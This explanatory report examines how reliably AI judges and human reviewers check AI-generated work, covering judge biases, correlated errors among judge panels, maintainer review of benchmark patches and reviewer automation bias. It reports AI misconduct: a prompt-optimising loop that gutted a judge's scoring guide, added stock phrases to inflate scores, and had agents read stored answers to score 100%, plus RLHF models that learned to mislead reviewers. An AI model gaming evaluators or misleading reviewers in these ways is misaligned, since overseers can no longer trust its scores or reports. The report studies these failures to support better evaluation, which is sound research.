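AI judges also respond to features of a draft that have little to do with its accuracy. Ansari and colleagues found that when AI judges assessed answers to doctors' questions, an answer twice as long as another tended to rank 1.31 places better and score 0.59 points higher out of five. They compared answers to the same question that were scored by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer. Longer answers may be more complete, which may explain part of the difference. But they also cite an experiment in which long medical answers still scored highly when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

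A judge that sees several drafts at once may favour one for its position in the list. A common precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie, as Pombal and colleagues did. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers and corrected for position, and the average self-preference stayed at 1.22 places. A loop avoids the problem if its evaluator sees one draft at a time, but not if the evaluator compares each revision with the previous draft.

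Style may explain much of self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so the sets contained none of the models' own writing. When authorship was hidden, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had chosen it.

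On the medical answers, by contrast, revealing names slightly weakened self-preference, by about 0.09 places. Hiding names is still a sensible precaution, but it can't remove the style of the text, which some judges may recognise as their own. When Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight models which programs they had written, self-preference appeared only for the programs the models recognised as their own.

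### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

If one judge makes too many mistakes, a developer might add more judges and take a majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each pair.

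The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong on about one pair in eleven.

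Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, their votes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes give no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the judges always err together. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges a developer adds, the total can't exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

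Judges from the same model family share even more of their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a model from a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt for an existing model. The panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel matched its best judge on one set of questions and did worse than that judge on two others. A panel can still be useful to a team that doesn't know which judge is best.

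In a loop, correlated errors reduce the protection that a second judge gives. Take the harder problems from the earlier worked example, where 200 of 1,000 drafts are correct and a judge accepts 95% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose the loop now accepts a draft only if two such judges both accept it. The chance that both accept a wrong draft is

$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)$$

This is 1% if the errors are independent, but about 4% if their correlation is 0.34. The table uses the two correlations from *SynthAVE*, on the assumption that they apply equally to correct and wrong drafts.

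| | One judge | Two judges, same family (0.53) | Two judges, different families (0.34) | Two independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts accepted | 190 | 186 | 184 | 181 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 80 | 46 | 32 | 8 |
| Error among accepted drafts | 29.6% | 19.9% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

A second judge helps in every case, and one from a different model family helps more. But a team that multiplied the two judges' false acceptance rates would expect 8 wrong drafts to get through, when the real number would be four to six times as high.

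Panels also reduce self-preference without removing it. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts with a majority vote of five judges from different families, the preference for GPT-5's failed programs fell from 20 times to about 4 times. Some of the remaining preference came from mistakes the judges shared. On tests that every model's program had failed, the judges agreed more often than expected by chance about which ones to pass.

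Repeated votes by a single model are a weaker remedy still. On two of the medical question sets, Jin and colleagues had each model check an answer nine times and took the majority verdict, which accepted 76% of wrong answers. MirageCheck used about the same number of calls to look for a deciding fact in the image, and accepted 56%. (The comparison covers only the 46% of cases in which every method returned a verdict.)

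## When the check is a person

A loop can pass a draft to a person when no test or AI judge is good enough to decide. Many of the studies described so far, including OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench, also use people as the reference check. But experts often disagree about the same work, and a reviewer who has seen an AI system's opinion may reach a different verdict from one who hasn't.

### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

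A project's developers may reject a patch that passes every test. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes go into a project. These four reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for issues in the maintainers' own projects. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

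METR put the patches on GitHub as pull requests and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written each one. Knowing this can affect reviewers' judgments. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two security patches, then told them that one was by a person and the other by an AI model. In fact, AI models had written both. Most participants ignored the label, but those who changed their choice tended to switch to the supposedly human patch. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), a label saying that the author had used AI did not bias code reviewers' ratings, but the author's job title did.

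The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some were verbose, ignored the project's conventions or were otherwise badly written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

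The maintainers' merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. That share is not quite the tests' error rate, because the tests were never meant to check style. A team that only needs the bug fixed could ignore the complaints about code quality, but not the other two kinds of complaint.

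### Adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency

METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections of AI patches were probably due to the reviewer or the study conditions rather than the patch.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, meaning its patches are accepted half as often as the human ones. The adjustment reduces the average gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate from 35 points to 24. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that passed, or about 42% after the adjustment.

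The division depends on an assumption about the maintainers' other kind of error. Their merge rate, $m$, follows the earlier formula for the share of drafts that an evaluator accepts, with $p$ now the share of patches that deserve merging:

$$m = p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

The human patches give $1-r = 0.68$. Dividing the merge rate $m$ by 0.68 gives $p$, the share of patches that deserve merging, only if maintainers never accept a bad patch ($a = 0$). If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a merge rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches deserved merging, rather than the 50% that the division gives.

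The adjustment also assumes that all 47 human patches deserved merging and that maintainers are no harsher on good AI patches than on good human ones. With so few human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The 34% would become 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a project's standards can rise after a merge. Many were probably over details, because the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to mergeable. The study doesn't show how often two maintainers would disagree about a patch, because each patch had only one reviewer.

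METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise in response to the maintainer's comments. A generate-and-revise loop would let the agents revise too, and complaints about style are probably among the easiest to fix. Better instructions might prevent many of these complaints.

The study also covers only part of one benchmark, one agent setup and models that are now at least a year old. The gap appeared in all three projects: 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. The evidence that the gap is widening is weak and mostly disappears when METR counts only the leading model of each period.

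The review conditions differed from normal practice too. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests. It also told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made their reviews more lenient and the measured gap smaller than the real one.

### Why METR found few wrongly rejected patches

METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI, by contrast, audited the same benchmark and found serious faults in most of the problems it examined.

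One reason is that OpenAI audited only problems that a model kept failing, while METR didn't pick its 31 patches for repeated failure. Those patches came from a pilot and a later check, and weren't a random sample.

The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether it actually had. A test that requires an unstated function name is faulty, but most of the patches it fails may be wrong for other reasons. The maintainers were also strict enough to reject about a third of the human patches, so they may have rejected valid patches among the 31 and missed some of the tests' mistakes.

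One issue in 27 is 3.7%, but in a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 19%. The faulty problems that OpenAI found make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so the two results are compatible.

### How often experts disagree

Other expert reviewers are inconsistent too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

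Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 59.9% of the time on how significant it was.

Chance could account for much of the 85.8% agreement, because the scientists considered most of the criticisms correct. Two people who each marked 89% of the criticisms as correct at random would agree 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.28. If both scientists were equally strict, these figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

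Kim and colleagues prefer another measure of agreement, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers and gives 0.82. That figure fairly summarizes the experts' overall agreement, but they usually disagreed about which criticisms were wrong, and an evaluator's main job is to catch wrong drafts.

Reviewers also notice different things. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points the first had raised, so one reviewer finding no fault is weak evidence that a paper has none. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the first reviewer's points.

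Two AI reviewers were much more alike. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the AI pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% of the human pairs. A second person therefore probably adds more new criticisms than a second AI model does, just as a judge from a new model family adds more than one from the same family. (The AI reviewers could raise at most five points each, which may have pushed them towards the same prominent faults.)

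### People and an AI judge on the same scale

Few studies report people's error rates in the same terms as an AI judge's. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) does so for conversations between customers and AI agents at Meta, using audited labels as the reference. Human reviewers had a J of 0.61 at spotting failures that were the agent's own fault, and the AI judge had 0.55. The judge did better at spotting failures caused by missing business information, with a J of 0.69 compared with the reviewers' 0.55.

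Luo and Gao also tested a combined process. A person and the judge label each conversation separately, and if they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and decides. The table shows how well each method judged whether one agent had completed the customer's task. The error rates are calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy.

| | Person alone | AI judge alone | Combined process |
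|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 35% | 13% | 15% |
| False rejection rate | 27% | 46% | 23% |
| J | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Error among accepted conversations | 49% | 33% | 29% |

When the person checked alone, nearly half of the conversations they marked as complete were incomplete. The combined process did best, but some of its advantage may come from the stronger reviewer. The paper gives no margins of error, and its percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 78 conversations.

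### Whether training teaches models to mislead reviewers

People may also make more mistakes when a generator has learned to win their approval. The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that score well on a stand-in for human approval, usually another model trained on people's ratings.

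Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the output, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of their mistakes. The human false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the question task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

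The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the reviewers wrote. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs than on those written before the training, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

In December 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a rebuttal, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had truncated the passages, leaving about 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The generator therefore often couldn't learn to answer correctly. The model that scored its answers never saw the passages, so it could only reward answers for sounding right.

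Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one version of the question task and switched to a newer model that could read longer texts. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not retrain the models for the other two settings or repeat the experiment with people. They agree that optimising for human approval can teach a model to mislead.

The rebuttal doesn't invalidate the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those trained models, but the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. Its faults are still relevant to loops, because a reviewer who can't see the source material, or has no time to read it, also has little to judge by except how convincing a draft sounds.

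### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

More recent studies mostly look at automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. This can occur even when the AI has not been trained to persuade. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating fluent AI answers often skimmed them, filled in gaps and overlooked contradictions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference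 was 14 points.

If the three sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the loss on the three cases with flawed recommendations was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical journal NEJM, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

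Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

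Warnings can reduce the damage. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average score from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw no warnings, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both warnings together, so it can't separate their effects.

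Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a classifier could not reliably tell from physicians' notes which of them had received a chatbot's assessment. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the assessments. But the comparison didn't measure how physicians responded when the chatbot was wrong.

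### Seeing the AI verdict first

Reviewers who read an AI system's verdict before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme. When people couldn't see the labels GPT-4 had suggested, 40% of those labels were also chosen by a majority of the five people who read each excerpt. When people could see the suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%. People who saw the suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster.

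Showing people an AI evaluator's suggestions before they label can make the evaluator look far better than it is. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 out of 1 against unaided labels, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The themes were partly a matter of opinion, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements, but labels made this way are no longer an independent check.

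In code review, an AI verdict also affects where people look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them, with or without a review by ChatGPT. Developers who had ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it pointed to. They found more low-severity faults than developers working alone but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. Faults that the AI misses are then more likely to escape the person too, so the person is a less independent second check.

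That experiment used GPT-4, and direct evidence about newer tools is scarce. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of automation bias in reviewing AI-written pull requests as future work.

The simplest precaution is to hide the AI verdict until the person has recorded their own, as Luo and Gao do for the first reviewer. Checking for anchoring afterwards is harder. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) labelled 201 items with an AI judge's verdict in view, then relabelled 59 of them with it hidden and gave 94.9% the same label. But the list of possible matches for each item had also changed, and the sample was too small to detect a ten-point effect reliably. Ravikumar therefore does not rule anchoring out.

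A team can also plant errors to measure how often its reviewers miss them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends inserting wrong AI labels into the work and rewarding people who catch them. Luo and Gao put conversations with known labels into reviewers' ordinary queue without telling them. Late in the audit, the reviewers' labels all matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao concluded that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers' errors, not that the reviewers had become perfect.

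## A loop that rewrote its own prompts to please a judge

The loops described so far revise one answer at a time, so a false acceptance lets through one wrong answer. A loop can also revise a prompt, the written instructions that an AI system follows on every task. If the evaluator accepts a worse prompt, every later answer can be worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running such loops on real contract review, legal compliance and code-quality rating, and lists the ways their scores went wrong.

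### How the loop accepted a change

Most of Wahi's test cases were contract clauses that human reviewers had marked as acceptable or as breaking a policy. In the compliance suites, an AI agent had to say whether a clause broke the policy, quote the offending words and explain the problem. Fixed rules scored the first two parts, and an AI judge decided whether the explanation matched the reviewer's. In two larger contract suites, the agent gave free-form answers and the judge alone scored them.

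One round of the loop, in the design that Wahi settled on, has five steps.

1. A model called the Critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause.
2. A second model, the Optimizer, drafts a small change to the agent's prompt.
3. Fixed rules check the text of the change.
4. A third model, the Teacher, reads the change and approves or rejects it.
5. A coordinating agent applies the change and runs the training cases again.

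If $S$ is the current prompt and $p$ the proposed change, the loop keeps the change only if

$$M(p) = 1, \qquad T(p) = 1, \qquad R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

Here $M(p)$ is 1 if the change passes every fixed rule, $T(p)$ is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and $R$ is the share of training cases that the agent passes. A change that breaks a fixed rule is rejected, even if the Teacher would have approved it.

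Only the last condition measures how the agent behaves, and $R$ depends on the judge and the labels. If either is wrong, a harmful change can raise $R$. The loop also keeps changes that don't affect the score.

A second, simpler loop worked on a judge instead of an agent. The judge rated the code in a directory from 1 to 5, and the loop rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. Senior engineers provided the reference ratings for only 15 of the 54 directories. A model rated the other 39, after Wahi tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average.

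Wahi is the report's only author and could not release the system. He tested a single family of models and usually ran each measurement once. The suites have between 9 and 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. The report is good evidence that these failures can happen in practice, but it can't show how common they are.

### Four times the score was wrong

In an early prototype, the code-rating judge differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser then replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. Without a guide, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the program that read its output recorded each missing rating as a 3. The average error fell to 0.92, so the loop selected the placeholder prompt.

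A judge that always gives the same rating can beat a useful judge on this measure. Suppose experts rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge puts them in the right order but rates each one point too high, so its average error is 1. Answering 3 every time has an average error of 0.5 but doesn't show which code is better. Comparing each new prompt's error with that of a constant rating would have exposed the problem, as would counting a missing rating as a failure.

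The next failure began with a program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels. If it didn't find a particular piece of text, it marked the clause as acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a breach. It therefore gave the label "acceptable" to an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, so the agent no longer had instructions for catching the same fault in other contracts. In a one-off test, the bad label would only have lowered the agent's score by a point.

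The optimiser also found, without being told, that the judge scoring explanations gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. A new prompt made the agent open every explanation with a preamble full of these terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. Raising a score without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

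Part of the rise may have come from correcting false rejections, since Wahi also found that this kind of judge rejected sound explanations that lacked a standard phrase. Precision measures which defects the agent finds, not how well it explains them. The suite is also small, with fewer than 20 cases, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13. No whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases.

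In early runs without proper isolation, agents could access stored copies of the expected answers and scored 100% on a 47-case contract suite, compared with 68.1% in a clean run. They also scored 100% on five other suites in the early runs, compared with between 35.3% and 88.9% in clean ones.

### Six attempts to fix the judge

The obvious response to a bad judge is to improve its instructions. Wahi measured six versions of the code-rating judge on the 54 directories.

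| Version | What changed | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
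| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last version did clearly better than the original. A language model writes its output in order, so if it gives the score first, it may then write a rationale to defend that score. Asking for the rationale first prevents that.

Wahi describes the gain as a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, but 42.6% is the worst version's score. Compared with the original, the best version agreed with the reference ratings on three more directories. If a change altered agreement on three directories at random, all three would improve one time in eight, and picking the best of five attempts makes a lucky result more likely. The fall in average error from 0.67 to 0.57 makes a real improvement more likely, but most of the reference ratings came from a model. The idea is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

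Tuning on a few cases also made the judge look better than it was. It matched the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 directories that Wahi used for tuning. With the same prompt, it matched on 51.9% of all 54 directories, which works out to about 41% of the 39 not used for tuning. Some of that drop may be due to a change in who supplied the reference ratings, because the engineers rated the 15 directories and a model rated the rest.

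### Why selection favours errors

Averaging an evaluator's scores over many drafts largely cancels out its random errors. A loop that keeps only the top-scoring draft loses this benefit, because a draft can score highest due to an error in its favor.

Suppose a loop tries 16 prompts, and the agent would pass 60% of cases in the long run with any of them. The loop tests each prompt on 16 cases and keeps the best. If the results vary independently, the winner will score just over 80% on average, although it is no better than the others. With 256 cases per prompt, the winner would score about 65%.

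*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for this overestimate. If one evaluator scores $N$ drafts, and quality and error both follow normal distributions, the winner's score is too high on average by

$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\; m_N$$

where $V$ is the variance of the errors and $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The last term, $m_N$, is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, about 1.0 for 4 drafts and 1.8 for 16. The overestimate is therefore largest when a loop compares many drafts of similar quality using a noisy score.

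Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in loops where a small model rewrote its own instructions for sorting questions and bank queries into categories. A fixed rule scored every answer, so there was no AI judge to exploit. With 16 test items and a competent starting prompt, the loops reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two tasks. On 600 items the loops had never used, accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 test items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, while the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8 points.

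Most of Wahi's suites are about as small as Hu and Tang's smaller set, so luck could produce sizeable gains even if every verdict were right. But larger suites take a lot of computation to run. In a run on Wahi's 100-case suite, the three models used about 15,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) to diagnose, draft and review a change, while running the suite used about 45 million.

Random error in a judge's scores usually makes a gain smaller than it looks but doesn't turn it into a loss. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, drafts with higher scores are still better on average. A constant error doesn't harm selection, because a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the drafts correctly, as Wahi notes in a follow-up paper, *Optimizing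 the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

Real quality falls when the evaluator overrates particular kinds of bad draft. Wahi's follow-up gives a numerical example with five possible outputs, in which the evaluator scores the three most common ones roughly correctly. The other two make up only 4% of outputs. Their true quality is 0.4 and 0.1, but they get the highest scores, 0.92 and 1.00. The table, calculated from Wahi's numbers, shows what happens if the system draws several outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

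| Outputs drawn | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selection mostly finds good work with 8 draws, because the overrated outputs often don't appear, but with 1,000 draws the worst of them nearly always appears and gets selected. Someone who checked the judge on a few dozen ordinary outputs might see one or two overrated ones and conclude that the judge was fine.

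Keeping the highest-scoring draft makes the standard for winning stricter with every attempt, so the result depends more and more on the mistakes the evaluator makes when it gives high scores. If the loop instead resampled until a draft passed a fixed test, extra attempts would not change the share of returned answers that are correct.

### Experiments with an independent measure

Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall in 2022. They used a large reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection became stronger, the large model's score for the winners rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ selection, the change in true score followed

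$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the evaluator. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger evaluators had a smaller $\beta$, so more selection was safe. The experiment could not show what people would have thought, because the "truth" was a model too.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's ratings of its own revisions with people's ratings. GPT-3.5 wrote and judged five rounds of revisions to 23 college application essays, and three people rated each version against the same criteria. The judge's ratings rose and stayed high, while the people's ratings fell in the last round. When the same model judged each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its ratings stayed close to the people's,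 so the shared conversation caused much of the gap. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4.

Selection alone can still fool a fresh judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge them. For a single program, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

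Frontier models can have the same problem. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) ran a loop in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Visible tests supplied half of the score, and each round started from the two best programs of the previous one. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 scored highly but failed the hidden tests. A typical program merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks.

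The gap appeared in the first round, so this loop mostly preserved a mistake that the generator and the judge shared from the start. On two of Gozel's four tasks, the generator wrote correct code immediately, which left nothing to exploit. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed only 4 bad programs out of 96 on the interval task.

One remedy is to have the judge solve the task itself, then compare its answer with the draft. In Zhou's experiments on school mathematics, this cut the false acceptance rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, on problems that the judge could nearly always solve. In Gozel's interval task, it eliminated the bad acceptances. But on a task that involved reading durations such as "1h30m", the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of bad programs that scored highly rose from 37 to 50 and from 41 to 75. Gozel suggests first checking whether the judge can solve the task, which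 costs pennies. The method is less useful for essays or designs, which have no single correct answer.

Agents can also pass tests that people write without meeting the goal. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so even an agent that wasn't trying to game the tests would show a gap.

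Some judges don't distinguish between versions well enough to guide a loop. In Kim's *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model converted pictures of tables into code and revised each result seven times. When two versions differed, the judge still gave them the same score 37% to 49% of the time. On financial tables, choosing the highest-scoring version gave slightly worse results than always keeping the first.

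### Checks that the judge cannot overrule

Wahi's main remedy is to let fixed rules overrule the AI reviewer. A change may add at most one example and normally edit at most two instructions. It may not have the agent read files or run commands, and the prompt must still specify the same output format. These checks need almost no computation, so they run first.

Over about 50 rounds, the loop's automatic safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed the fixed rules and the Teacher's review but lowered the score when the agent ran, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others broke the limit on examples because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three. The count also includes the gutted prompt, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Nobody measured how many bad changes got through, so the 13 interventions don't give an error rate.

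A change that adds stock phrases can satisfy all of these rules and also raise the score. The Teacher might flag the change, but it is also an AI judge, and it reads text that another model has revised to pass its review.

Held-out cases are meant to catch changes that work only on the training cases. The loop keeps them away from the models that propose and review changes, and records only the overall pass rate. In the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers gains this similar unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often changed the result by one case. The compliance suites had fewer than 20 cases each, too few for held-out cases.

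Testing on more cases would not have exposed the stock phrases, because the same judge would have rewarded them there too. Wahi's follow-up notes that new cases reveal memorisation, but that detecting a shortcut that works on the judge on every case requires a different evaluator.

Wahi found the remaining remedy by accident. One contract case had a faulty reference answer that treated a single full stop as a fatal breach. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so when agents passed the case, Wahi knew that they had seen the answers. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. If an agent passes one, the loop stops for an investigation before anyone trusts the score. The method can expose leaks that nobody anticipated, but an agent that uses stock phrases would fail the planted case and raise no alarm.

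An unpassable case is also a wrong label, like the one that led to the agent losing its tax rules. If it counts towards the training score, the loop can raise that score by damaging the prompt to pass the case. Wahi's follow-up therefore recommends reporting these cases separately from the quality score. It also advises treating a pass as a warning rather than proof of cheating, since an ambiguous case or a software fault can also produce one.

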